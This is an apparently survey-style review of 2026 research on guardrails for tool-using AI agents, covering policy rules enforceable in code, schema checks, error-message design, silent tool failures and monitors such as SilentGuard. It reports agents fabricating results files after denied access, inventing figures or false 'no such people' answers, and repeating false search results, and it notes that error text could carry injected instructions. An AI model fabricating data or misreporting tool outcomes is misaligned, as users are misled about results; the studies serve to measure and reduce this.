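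The airline's cancellation tool takes only a ticket number, so a check on its arguments can't compare the ticket's owner with the customer. Hong and colleagues added a user ID to the tool's arguments to allow the comparison, and made similar additions to 6 of the 16 airline tools and 6 of the 8 medical tools. Kang and colleagues have no ownership rule on their list. When they compared a model-written checklist with the policy text, they marked its ownership check as unsupported by the policy. The check therefore adds to Hong and colleagues' rule count but not to Kang and colleagues', though a sensible airline would want it anyway.

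**Explicit consent.** The consent rule also requires the agent to list the details of a change before asking the customer to agree to it. Kang and colleagues label the rule process-level, while Hong and colleagues allow a coded confirmation step. Without that step, code can enforce only part of the rule. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, built a guardrail that looks for a yes in the customer's own messages. But their rules for measuring violations leave out the duty to list the details first, because they found no way to check it in code.

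Kang and colleagues count the four grounds for cancelling a ticket as one process-level requirement. Counted separately, they would be four rules, three of which code can check from the airline's records. Code can't check the fourth, insurance, from the records alone because it also depends on the customer's reason for cancelling.

Both studies classify the rule against unprompted offers of compensation as one that the checks they consider cannot enforce. An agent can break this rule by writing a sentence, without calling any tool.

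Some labels are debatable even under a study's own definitions. Kang and colleagues classify as argument-level the rule that a changed booking must keep the same origin and destination. The call contains the new flights, but the original destination is in the reservation, so the check needs a lookup. Both research teams sorted the rules themselves, so differences of a few rules shouldn't carry much weight.

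### What developers have put into code

Sankar and colleagues wrote the rules for all three τ²-bench companies in code. Their guardrail, LeanGuard, has 45 rules covering 43 tools in 583 lines of Lean.

| Company | Tools | Rules | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 16 | 17 | 97 |
| Airline | 14 | 14 | 288 |
| Phone company | 13 | 14 | 136 |
| Shared definitions | | | 62 |

Two of each company's rules are general rules that list the permitted tools and check the form of each call. The remaining 39 rules express the companies' own requirements, and 12 of those are for the airline. These 12 don't correspond one to one with the 43 requirements that Kang and colleagues found, because LeanGuard's rules on cancellation eligibility and valid bookings each combine several conditions.

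Sankar and colleagues formalised only the part of each policy that they judged tools could enforce, so we can't tell what share of all the requirements their 45 rules cover. They left out, among other requirements, limits on handing a customer to a human too early, the duty to collect all items before an exchange, and a cap on how much extra data a phone customer can buy in total. Code could enforce more than these 45 rules, since it could apply the data cap by keeping a running total.

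Yu and colleagues had a language model translate the same airline policy into rules built from a fixed list of conditions. Automatic checks removed rules that could never work, leaving ten. They also wrote 16 rules by hand as a reference for measuring violations. Rule counts for the airline policy therefore include 10, 14, 16, 43 and 51, depending on who counted and for what purpose.

Yu and colleagues' rules also contained a translation error. The airline forbids changes to basic economy flights, so the guardrail blocked every use of the flight-change tool on those bookings. But the same tool also changes cabin class, which the policy allows for basic economy as long as the flights stay the same, and the guardrail rejected these upgrades too. Their handwritten set contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets didn't reveal it. They found it only by examining individual rejections.

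### Less formal policies

Airline rules usually name the facts they depend on, such as the ticket class or the hours since booking, but many other instructions for agents are less specific. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the instruction files that 64 software projects give to coding agents. Language models extracted and labelled the statements, and people checked a sample of 100. Of the 1,361 rules, 83% concerned things that software can observe, such as file contents, commands and network connections, while the rest concerned only how the agent reasons or communicates.

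Only 26% of those observable rules, or about 22% of all the rules, were complete enough to code from the text alone. Another 64% required knowledge of the project. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" doesn't give the command that runs the tests. The remaining 9% depended on the current task, like a ban on updating dependencies without approval. In these projects, code can enforce 83% of all the rules if someone fills in the missing details, but only 22% without them. A company whose manual resembles these files more than an airline's fare rules should expect a similar gap.

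### How often agents break each rule and what it costs

All these counts give every rule the same weight. A company cares more about the losses that a guardrail prevents. If agents break rule i with frequency f(i) and each breach costs h(i), perfect enforcement of the codable rules prevents this share of the loss:

Σ f(i)h(i) over the codable rules / Σ f(i)h(i) over all rules.

Suppose a policy has ten rules and code can enforce eight of them. Agents break each of the eight once per 1,000 runs and each of the other two 20 times, and every breach costs $50. The eight rules account for $400 of losses per 1,000 runs and the other two for $2,000. Enforcing 80% of the rules in code would then prevent only about 17% of the losses.

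Code could also catch a much larger share of breaches than the rule count suggests, because a few codable rules may account for most of them. In Yu and colleagues' airline runs with a small open model, the consent rule produced 61% of the guardrail's 226 rejections, and the rule on eligibility for cancellation produced another 23%. In the shop runs, the consent rule produced 84% of 208 rejections. LeanGuard rejected 180 calls under the airline's consent rule, four under its rule on passenger changes and two under its rule on baggage. These figures overstate the number of separate mistakes, since an agent may repeat a rejected call, but they suggest that a company could get much of a guardrail's benefit from one well-built confirmation step.

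How often agents break a rule also depends on how the developers interpret it. Without the guardrail, 66% of the calls that changed the airline's records broke at least one of Yu and colleagues' 16 reference rules, if every change needs its own confirmation. If one confirmation can cover several changes the agent announced together, the figure falls to 37%. Roughly 100 of the 234 violating calls therefore count as violations only under the stricter reading of one sentence.

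None of these studies measures how much harm a breach does. Making two announced changes after the user says yes once may do no harm, while refunding a flight that the passenger has already taken costs the airline the fare. The frequency figures also leave out breaches of rules that nobody has coded. Yu and colleagues' first set of rules for the shop had no working test for refunds sent to the wrong card or for exchanges of an item for itself. When they added those two rules, the measured violation rate of the same unguarded runs rose from 27.7% to 30.8%.

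## Experiments that vary schemas and error messages

Several research groups have studied how agents behave after a check rejects a call, which counting rules doesn't show. They kept the task and the underlying tools fixed and changed only the tool descriptions or the explanations of rejections.

Sigdel and Baral built tools for diagnosing software faults, such as tools that search logs, read files and run tests. In one group of runs the agent got a prose description of the tools, in another it got a schema, and in the third it got the same schema plus detailed error messages that identified the field at fault. They generated the prose and the schema from a single specification, so the agent had the same information about the tools in every run.

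They counted malformed calls, valid calls that the system couldn't carry out, and semantic misuse. To score semantic misuse, they listed the sequences of calls that would solve each task, allowing for branches and different orders. A valid call counted as misuse if it fitted none of these sequences, given what the agent had found so far. A good approach could therefore be scored as misuse because it wasn't on the list.

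| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that could not run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Semantic misuse | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Total | 6.86 | 6.75 | 6.75 |

The schema cut malformed calls by 31%, but semantic misuse more than tripled, and the total number of errors hardly changed. A malformed call can't also count as semantic misuse, so some of the increase may be poor choices that weren't counted until the model got the format right. Detailed error messages made no difference.

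This pilot is very weak evidence about useful agents. It tested one 0.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, on eight tasks, and none of the 276 scored runs completed a task, so it can't show whether schemas or detailed errors help an agent succeed. It does give one example of an agent whose calls became better formed but no more useful.

### Sound decisions in the wrong form

A schema check can also reject a call that reflects a good decision. Liu, Tan and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026). They wrote 2,748 requests for simulated devices and services, such as thermostats, calendars and robot vacuums, which had 168 operations in all. They rewrote the tools in 31 other ways that allow exactly the same actions.

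One rewrite merges all the tools for a device into a single tool called "execute". To set a thermostat, the agent has to call "execute", give "set_thermostat" as the operation, and put the room in a field called "set_thermostat::zone". An agent that calls "set_thermostat" directly fails the schema check, even with the right room and temperature.

Normally the software rejected such calls and let the agent try again. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also measured success when the software carried out the action that the call plainly meant. These are the success rates for the four models with the largest gaps on the merged tool:

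| Model | Original tools | Merged tool, wrong form rejected | Merged tool, wrong form carried out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77% | 7% | 76% | 69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | 36% | 74% | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 36% | 60% | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77% | 55% | 70% | 15 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B usually chose the right actions but kept writing them in the wrong form, even after receiving errors. Using constrained decoding on only the first call raised its success rate on the merged tool from 7% to 74%. A one-sentence explanation of the merged tool helped Qwen3-4B about as much as constrained decoding did.

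The gap was at most two points for the newer Qwen3.5 models on every rewrite in this comparison. They still had trouble with some other designs, and their success rate fell by 58 to 64 points when the merged tool took its arguments in a single nested object. The success rate of GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, also varied by 32 points between equivalent descriptions.

Rejecting off-schema calls sometimes worked better than carrying them out. On a design that grouped the tools into 12 classes, Qwen2.5-14B scored 13 points higher when the software rejected these calls. This may be because some of them also contained wrong values, which the model could fix when it retried. Carrying out off-schema calls is also riskier outside the laboratory. Liu and colleagues could translate each call mechanically because they had designed every rewrite to match the original tools, but a payment service that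 receives an unknown field may have to guess what the agent meant.

### How often current models make malformed calls

Very small models fail mostly by producing malformed calls. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) tested models with under 2 billion parameters and found that 89.4% of failures were outputs from which the software couldn't recover valid JSON, the usual format for tool calls. Only 0.5% were wrong values, but the test recorded only the first error in each output, so it may have missed others.

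*Agent Seer* (2026) graded tool calls to services such as Git and Redis. Wrong values were the main problem in 223 of 360 argument failures. Wrong formats, wrong types, missing arguments and wrong argument names together accounted for 93. A schema check could catch most errors of these kinds.

In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of six larger models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro. The 580 scenarios cover office and customer-service work, such as managing a calendar or looking up orders. Seven of the eight authors work at Vectara, which sells one of the three agent platforms they tested.

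| Failure | Example | Share of each model's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required call | Creating an event without checking for conflicts | 36–57% |
| Repeated call | Calling the same unsuitable tool again | 20–32% |
| Wrong tool | Looking for free slots instead of conflicts | 13–25% |
| Invalid or missing arguments | Writing a date in the wrong format | 5–17% |
| Wrong order | Cancelling an order before checking eligibility | 1–4% |

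Only the fourth row includes malformed calls, and it also includes well-formed calls with incorrect values. A perfect schema check would therefore catch at most about a sixth of any model's failures. It can't catch a missing call, because there is nothing to inspect.

Unfamiliar tools can make malformed calls common again. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), GPT-5 averaged 8.7 calls per task that left out a required argument at one difficulty level, and MiniMax-M2 averaged 13.4 at the hardest level. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B produced malformed calls on 24.8% of requests when a merged tool had a separate set of arguments for each operation.

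Changing the format of tool calls can also expose a weakness in a model. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) gave 14 models the same tasks with calls written either as JSON or as program code. Eleven did at least as well with code. The other three wrote a backslash and the letter n where their programs needed line breaks, so any program longer than one line failed with a syntax error.

### How an error message leads to a corrected call

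An error message is most useful when it gives the model a fact it didn't have. Ray and Goyal (2026) tested this with a text adventure game in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*. A model had up to four attempts to write a short plan that would win the game, and it received an error message after each invalid plan.

In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command was invalid. The basic error message only marked the command as not admissible at that point. A fuller message included the command's position in the plan, its text and up to 12 commands that the game would accept. The model replaced "open chest" with a command to examine the chest, and the new plan won the game.

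| Error message | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic error | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Location and rejected command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Same, plus valid commands, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Same, plus valid commands, in labelled fields | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the list of valid commands, and presenting the list in prose or labelled fields made little difference. More attempts didn't make up for missing information. On a subset of 15 games, Qwen won four games with the basic error message whether it had four attempts or eight. Where the valid options are known in advance, a developer can put them in the schema so that the model has them before its first call.

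More capable models may need less help with malformed calls. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. They replayed each task up to a chosen call, replaced that call with a failing one, and continued from there with different error messages. Some of the failing calls lacked a required field, and others had a value such as "40 gallons" where the tool needed a number. The models recovered from these two errors in 79% to 88% of trials, and no message changed the rate by more than four points compared with "Operation failed." The models could already find the fault by comparing their call with the schema.

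Wording mattered much more when the fault lay outside the call:

| Error text | Expired login | Missing permission | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61% | 0% | 59% |
| Cause only | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| Cause and the tool to call | 84% | 53% | 88% |

For the expired login, Xu and Wu also tried a message that said to run a command in a terminal, but the agents had no terminal. The average recovery rate fell to 45%. Although GPT-6 Astra had a login tool, it recovered in only 6% of trials, compared with 75% when the message gave only the cause. It usually stopped and left the repair to the user.

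The rate-limit results show that a more informative message can also reduce recovery. An agent usually stopped when told only that it had reached a limit, but it often retried after receiving "Operation failed." The test favored retrying because the repeated call always worked immediately. A real service might have refused that call, so stopping would often have been reasonable.

Where the error message appears in the conversation can also affect whether a model corrects its call. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave six open models error messages that named the value to change, such as an empty field that needed text. When the message stayed in the tool's result, five of the six corrected the call in 2% to 80% of cases. When the software removed the failed call and restated the error in the user's message, the same five almost always acted correctly.

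The change had a serious side effect for the sixth model, Llama-3.1-8B, which kept calling the tool when an error was impossible to fix, even after the instruction "Do not call any tool again." Keeping the failed call in the conversation and adding a new message after it made the model stop in 59 of 60 cases. Woo and colleagues also warn that putting a tool's text in a user message gives the text more authority, which an attacker could exploit by writing instructions into an error.

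General advice about recovering from errors has had mixed results. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) planted tool errors in an isolated copy of GitLab, a service for managing software projects. In three comparisons with a neutral reminder, recovery advice changed success by −8.33, 0.00 and +1.06 points, but the last two were inconclusive because some outcomes were missing. Revised advice helped the older GPT-4o mini, while stronger models already completed the recoverable cases without it.

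### When the retry is valid but still wrong

Suppose an agent requests a refund of "forty dollars" on a ticket that cost $140. The tool returns an error saying the amount must be a number, and the agent sends 40. The schema check accepts the corrected call, but the refund is still $100 too small.

The adventure-game results contain many retries of this kind. Of Qwen's 50 runs, 35 ended on an invalid command with the basic error, compared with two when the error listed the valid commands in prose. But wins rose by only 21, so the number of runs that ended with neither an invalid command nor a win went from one to 13. For Llama, that number went from one to 17. The list showed which commands the game would accept, but not which ones led to the goal.

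Agents also rarely notice a wrong value if no error follows. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports an experiment that put one wrong but schema-valid argument into an agent's first call. In runs where the agent executed at least one call and every call passed validation, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Across all runs, the planted argument turned 286 correct answers into wrong ones, and in 157 of those cases the agent never repeated the call with the right value.

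An agent can respond even to a clear refusal with a valid but harmful action. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six tasks that required data from a service, then had the service deny access. When the agent received only the ordinary error, Qwen3-32B wrote a results file with made-up data in three of the six runs, and Qwen3-8B did so in two. When the software added an instruction to report the problem, neither model wrote such a file in any of the 12 runs.

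Agents that recover from their errors succeed more often, but not always. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs containing errors. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 20.6% when they recovered from none, and 18.0% when they recovered from only some. Task difficulty may explain part of the difference, since it is easier both to recover from errors and to finish when the task is easy.

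Naik and colleagues measured how much retries could improve a broader set of checks. Before each tool call, three guardrails checked for bad arguments, omitted tools and unnecessary calls. If any found a problem, the agent received a combined explanation and could retry up to twice before the system blocked the call and alerted a person. All three guardrails were model reviewers running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the paper calls them rule-based.

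Without the guardrails, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of the 580 scenarios. The guardrails fixed 30 of those failures and turned two of the 429 successes into failures, a net gain of 4.8 percentage points. Gains across the six models ranged from 2.8 to 7.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also helped write the scenarios and graded the results, so the grader may have shared some of the guardrails' mistakes, although its grades matched those of human graders in 56 of 60 sampled cases. The guardrails ran only before a tool call, so they could not catch an agent that skipped the last call it needed and went straight to its answer.

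IBM's SPARC produced a smaller gain on τ-bench's airline tasks. Wright and colleagues found that it raised GPT-4o's pass^1 from 0.470 to 0.485 and its pass^4 from 0.260 to 0.300, a difference of two tasks. With SPARC's corrections, the agent still failed more than half of its single attempts.

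## Tests of tools that return wrong answers without an error

A commercial people-search service returns 28,417 records when an agent asks for the job level "vp" at companies with 51 to 200 employees. If the agent writes "vice_president" instead, the service returns none. Both replies have the success code 200 and no error message. In the schema experiments, a rejection gave the agent something to correct, but here the agent can't tell whether the database has no such people or the service didn't recognise the term.

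Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, made four calls to this service that differed only in how they wrote the two filters:

| Job level | Company size | Records |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | no filter | 160,884 |

The last two counts are identical, so the service must have discarded "51-200", which has a hyphen instead of the required comma. Most of the 160,884 records are from companies of the wrong size. An agent might question an empty result, but this one looks like a success because it is a long list of real vice presidents.

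### Comparing three calls

Li and colleagues automated this comparison. For each filter, their program makes one call without the filter, one with a valid value and one with an altered value. It then compares the number of records returned and the identities of the first five. For the company-size filter, the three calls returned 160,884, 28,417 and 160,884 records. The altered call matches the call without the filter, so the service ignored the altered value.

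| Result of the altered call | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An error | Honest error |
| Same as with the valid value | The service understood the variant |
| Nothing, although the valid value finds records | Silent failure: empty result |
| Same as without the filter | Silent failure: discarded filter |
| Anything else | Silent failure: the service read the value as something different |

The altered values imitate what a language model might write, such as a synonym, different capitalization, or "uk" where the service expects "gb".

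The comparison works only if the valid value changes the result. Li and colleagues left out 42 parameters whose valid values did not change it, and some of those may be filters that the service always ignores. Live data also changes between calls. One query returned 3,216,043 records and, two calls later, 3,216,042. The researchers therefore made each unfiltered call twice and allowed for small differences.

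### Constraints in schemas and constraints in prose

A schema check can enforce a constraint only if the schema contains it. Li and colleagues call a parameter machine-checkable if its schema declares a list of allowed values, a pattern, a format or a numeric limit. Other constraints appear only in the description, as a sentence for the caller to read. They ran 219 altered calls on 71 parameters from 27 vendors. Leaving out the variants that the services understood, these were the results:

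| Where the constraint appears | Honest errors | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| In the schema | 111 of 111 | 0 of 111 |
| Only in prose | 17 of 61 | 44 of 61 |

All four authors are affiliated with Monid, the company whose gateway they used to make the calls. The gateway gives callers a single interface to many vendors and checks each call against the published schema. Its validator produced 110 of the 111 honest errors, and those calls never reached the vendors. The perfect score therefore mostly shows that the gateway's schema check works, and gives little information about how the vendors' own software would have handled the same bad values.

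The 44 silent failures are more informative, because those calls passed the validator and the vendors' software then reported success. But Li and colleagues tested only services that read data and cost at most two cents per call, so the 72% failure rate may not hold for other services.

The gateway's rejections were also more useful than the vendors'. Every gateway rejection named the faulty parameter and listed its legal values, while all 14 vendor rejections consisted of "Invalid input: HTTP 400". A validator can list the legal values only if someone has put them in the schema.

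Li and colleagues examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public interface descriptions and found that only 15.2% had any machine-checkable constraint, while 7.5% had a list of allowed values. Many of the others don't need a constraint, such as a search phrase, which can be almost any text. Parameters whose descriptions state a constraint that their schema lacks are a better measure of the problem. They appeared in 40.1% of the documents but made up at most 2.4% of all parameters. An agent that uses many services is therefore likely to encounter one.

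### Putting the allowed values in the schema

Li and colleagues then gave 12 models ordinary requests, such as finding people who work in human resources at US companies. Another vendor's people-search service has a department filter that accepts "hr" but returns nothing for "human_resources". The filter's description gives one example, "executive". The models failed on all 88 attempts that depended on this filter. They failed on 9 of 178 attempts that depended on two other filters, whose descriptions gave more of the accepted values.

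When Li and colleagues put the department list in the schema, failures fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. Reading the list was usually enough, since only 3 of 395 calls with such lists contained an unlisted value, which a schema check would reject.

A value that passes the schema check may still be wrong. Li and colleagues found the accepted departments by trial and error, and their list has no entry for engineering. Unless they missed one, a model asked to find engineers has to use a related department, such as research. A list compiled this way can also go out of date, and the schema check would then wrongly block departments that the vendor had added.

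A car-search service describes one of its fields as "Vehicle condition: used or new", but it also accepts "cpo" for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models entered "used" on all 23 attempts and received 21 plausible but wrong listings. The three-call comparison can't detect this error, because "used" is a valid value and the filter works. Adding "cpo" to a list in the schema fixed the error.

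Models don't need a list of accepted values when those values follow a familiar standard. One service didn't document the values for its language filter and returned nothing for full language names, but every model used codes such as "en" and "es" without help.

### What agents tell the user

Li and colleagues also let the models continue until they answered the user. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result. The models tried a different value in only 11 of those 94 runs and never found the people. One model searching for information security staff tried "security" and then "cybersecurity", but the accepted term was "it". Another model removed the department filter and received 42,619,384 records.

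In 41% of the 94 runs, the answer stated that no such people existed, and in 12% it contained an invented figure. For example, one model answered that about 120,000 people work in human resources at US companies. Most answers included some caution, and at least one suggested that the filter value might be wrong. The 12% detection rate counts only retries, so it probably understates how often models recognized a possible problem. But a cautious answer still leaves the user to work out what went wrong, and the user knows even less about the service than the agent does.

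An explicit error makes an honest answer much more likely. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave the older model Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions that it could answer only with a tool, and made every tool result unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it asserted a value that the result couldn't support or gave a false reason for refusing. None of the answers were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% were dishonest when it reported success and returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value.

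Requiring the model to begin its answer with a line marking the retrieval as OK or FAILED cut dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9% overall. This instruction is easy to add, but the test included no usable results, so it doesn't measure how often the model would mark a usable result as FAILED. A careful reader could also have recognised most of the test's results as bad.

Agents have more trouble with wrong results that look normal. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results of web searches, a code executor and a second model that summarised documents. Across 14 models, agents repeated a plausible false search result in 68.0% of cases, a false claim from a summary in 40.1% and a wrong calculation in 35.5%.

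Repeating a search result is often reasonable, since people give agents search tools to find information the model lacks. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested questions that the models answered correctly without tools. When given false search results, the models still changed their correct answers 56.4% of the time. The rate was 33% to 40% for four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after receiving altered search results.

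### Partial data and a second model as monitor

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) compared silent failures with visible ones in the same tasks. They gave agents 30 multi-step tasks and access to real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. In each run, they broke one tool call in one of nine ways, such as denying access to a file, locking a database or returning only some of the rows. Every task had another way to get the answer.

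A separate model compared each final answer with the known one. It graded an answer as fabricated if it asserted wrong or unsupported values, and as an honest failure if it gave no result or reported that the data was unavailable. These are the shares for the 2,100 runs with a planned fault:

| Agent's model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
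| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| All four | 45.6% | 37.1% | 17.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. The type of fault mattered even more than the model. Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs with partial data, compared with 15.3% of runs with denied permission. Of the denied-permission runs, 78.1% ended in an honest failure. The partial-data figure is probably too low, because the fault didn't change the tool's output in 84 of the 307 partial-data runs.

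"Fabricated" is a harsh word for some of these answers. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up correctly but reported the sum, $32,000, as the total revenue for the whole table, which was $48,750.

Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of the reply caused the difference by breaking the same calls at the same points and changing only the reply. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with a denial. Telling agents never to invent data reduced fabrication across all faults from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it didn't help with partial data, where an agent that mistakes part of a table for the whole has no reason to apply the instruction.

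Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that combines a second, stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) with coded checks. After a visible error, the monitor model reviews each later step and can send the agent advice. Before the agent submits its answer, code checks whether the values in the answer appear in any tool output and recalculates simple totals, counts and averages. The monitor model then checks whether the agent has answered the question it was given. If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise.

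With the monitor, the share of correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. An earlier version, which only asked the model whether an answer was fabricated, rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It acts only after a visible error, so it did not act in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. The coded checks also miss partial data when there is no visible error. In the sales example, recalculating the total from the rows the agent received gives $32,000 again, so the check passes.

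### Bad values in later calls

A wrong result can also spread into later tool calls. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built *PlanBench-XL*, a set of 327 retail tasks in which an agent has to search among 1,665 tools and use the output of one as the input to another. In some runs, they replaced tools the agent needed with ones that returned an error, silently returned a bad value (such as a refund status of "tuna"), or did a related but different job. They always left at least one working route to the answer.

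Agents used the bad value in a later call after 42.2% of silent failures. The rate was 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama-3.3-70B. No agent used the text of an error message in a later call. When only one working route remained, accuracy was also lower with silent failures than with either of the other two kinds of replacement.

A guardrail on the later call may stop the error from spreading. If the next tool's schema lists the permitted refund statuses, a schema check will reject "tuna" but will accept "approved" even if the company refused the refund.

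### Detecting an impossible result

A check on a single reply can't catch a wrong count that looks normal, but a few extra queries sometimes can. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, built a harness called SilentGuard that tests results against invariants, which are properties that must hold if a service works correctly. Its main test uses the fact that every record either meets a condition or doesn't:

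N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose a catalogue has 250 samples that passed quality control, of which 90 are tumour samples and 160 are not. An agent asks for tumour samples that passed. A working service returns 90. SilentGuard's two extra queries, for non-tumour samples that passed and for all samples that passed, return 160 and 250, so the equation holds (90 + 160 = 250). If the service ignores the tumour condition, it returns 250 for all three queries. Since 250 + 250 isn't 250, at least one of the counts must be wrong. SilentGuard repeats the test for each condition, so a query with three conditions requires six extra queries.

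Other kinds of request need other tests:

- For a list, the harness checks that every record meets the filter and that none appears twice.
- For a single filter, it changes the value and checks that the count changes too.
- For a service with a published list of parameters, it rejects any call that uses a parameter not on the list.

If a result fails one of these tests, SilentGuard repeats the call. If the new result also fails, SilentGuard removes the value from the reply and tells the agent not to guess. It then accepts only a count that has passed the test. After rejecting two other answers, it reports that the count cannot be determined.

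Dip and colleagues tested seven open models on questions about a catalogue of 400 records. They added six faults to the catalogue software, such as ignoring the last filter or replacing "and" with "or". Each fault lasted for the whole run and produced replies that looked normal.

| Protection | Wrong | Correct | No count given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| A model judges the test results and advises the agent | 71.2% | 17.4% | 11.4% |
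| Warning that the result failed | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| Warning, plus permission to give no count | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% |
| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |

The judging model flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but the agent still reported the count in 77.4% of the flagged runs. Allowing agents to give no count greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. With SilentGuard, no model's share exceeded 4%. Three newer models from the GPT-5.6 family followed the same pattern, and their share of wrong answers fell from 70.2% to 0.5%.

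### The cost of withholding results

When SilentGuard prevented a wrong answer, it almost always did so by giving no answer. Under faults, the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, probably in many cases because SilentGuard blocked answers that were correct. For example, one of the six faults makes the service ignore "not", which leaves an ordinary count correct but breaks SilentGuard's own test queries. When the service worked properly, accuracy was 84.9% with or without SilentGuard.

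Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −λ. The results above then give a run with a fault an average value of 0.164 − 0.740λ without protection and 0.024 − 0.017λ with SilentGuard. These are equal when λ is about 0.19, so withholding answers is better when a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good. Dip and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of runs had a fault, an unprotected agent would answer 90% of the questions and get 24.6% of those answers wrong, while an agent with SilentGuard would answer 67% and get 3.3% of those wrong.

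The researchers also tried letting the harness repair the count by combining other queries. For the faults it was designed for, this gave 57.3% correct answers and only 3.0% wrong ones. The researchers then wrote six new faults and ran the harness on 216 questions without an agent. The repair method returned 102 wrong counts, including 49 repairs it had marked as verified. SilentGuard released 53 wrong counts, all caused by faults its test can't detect, while an unprotected system released 132.

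The test cannot detect a fault that keeps the equation true. Suppose that 90 of the 250 samples are labelled "tumour", 20 are labelled "tumour-adjacent" and 140 have other labels, and the service matches any label that begins with "tumour". It returns 110 for tumour samples and 140 for the rest. The two counts add up to 250, so the test passes even though the tumour count is 20 too high.

Repeating a call is a simpler way to recover, but it works only if the fault is temporary. Dip and colleagues also used ToolMaze, a set of tasks from *When Tools Fail* (2026) in which some silent faults affect only the first call to a tool. On those tasks, agents succeeded 60.4% of the time when the harness sent every call twice and 47.6% of the time with SilentGuard. But sending every call twice also repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run, and it left 74.4% of answers wrong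 on the catalogue's lasting faults.

### Turning a silent failure into an error

Dip and colleagues also tested 15 public research databases and found that 10 ignored at least one filter whose name was plausibly misspelled. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned a count of 2,921,148 when the correct count was 4,225. Three databases ignored a valid filter if its value contained a typo. Six returned fewer records per page than the caller requested, without an error.

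Agents could recover from some of these failures when a guardrail reported the error. Dip and colleagues gave the seven open models documentation for nine of the databases with one filter name slightly wrong. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. Nearly all of this improvement came from a basic schema check that rejected parameters that weren't on the published list, and that check alone did equally well. The rejection included the permitted names, so the agent could often pick the right one and try again.

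The same check misses errors in which the parameter name is right but the value is wrong. In another test, the documentation for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, gave dates in the wrong format. The service ignored those dates and returned the unfiltered count. With only the parameter check, every answer was wrong. SilentGuard's value test cut the share of wrong answers to 20.0%, but the agents gave the correct count only 2.9% of the time and no count the other 77.1%.

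### Missing information in scientific tools

A tool can also mislead an agent by omitting information. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) examined 15 biological and medical databases that agents can use through ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools. Each database's programming interface can drop information, and so can the wrapper, the code that presents the interface to the agent as a tool.

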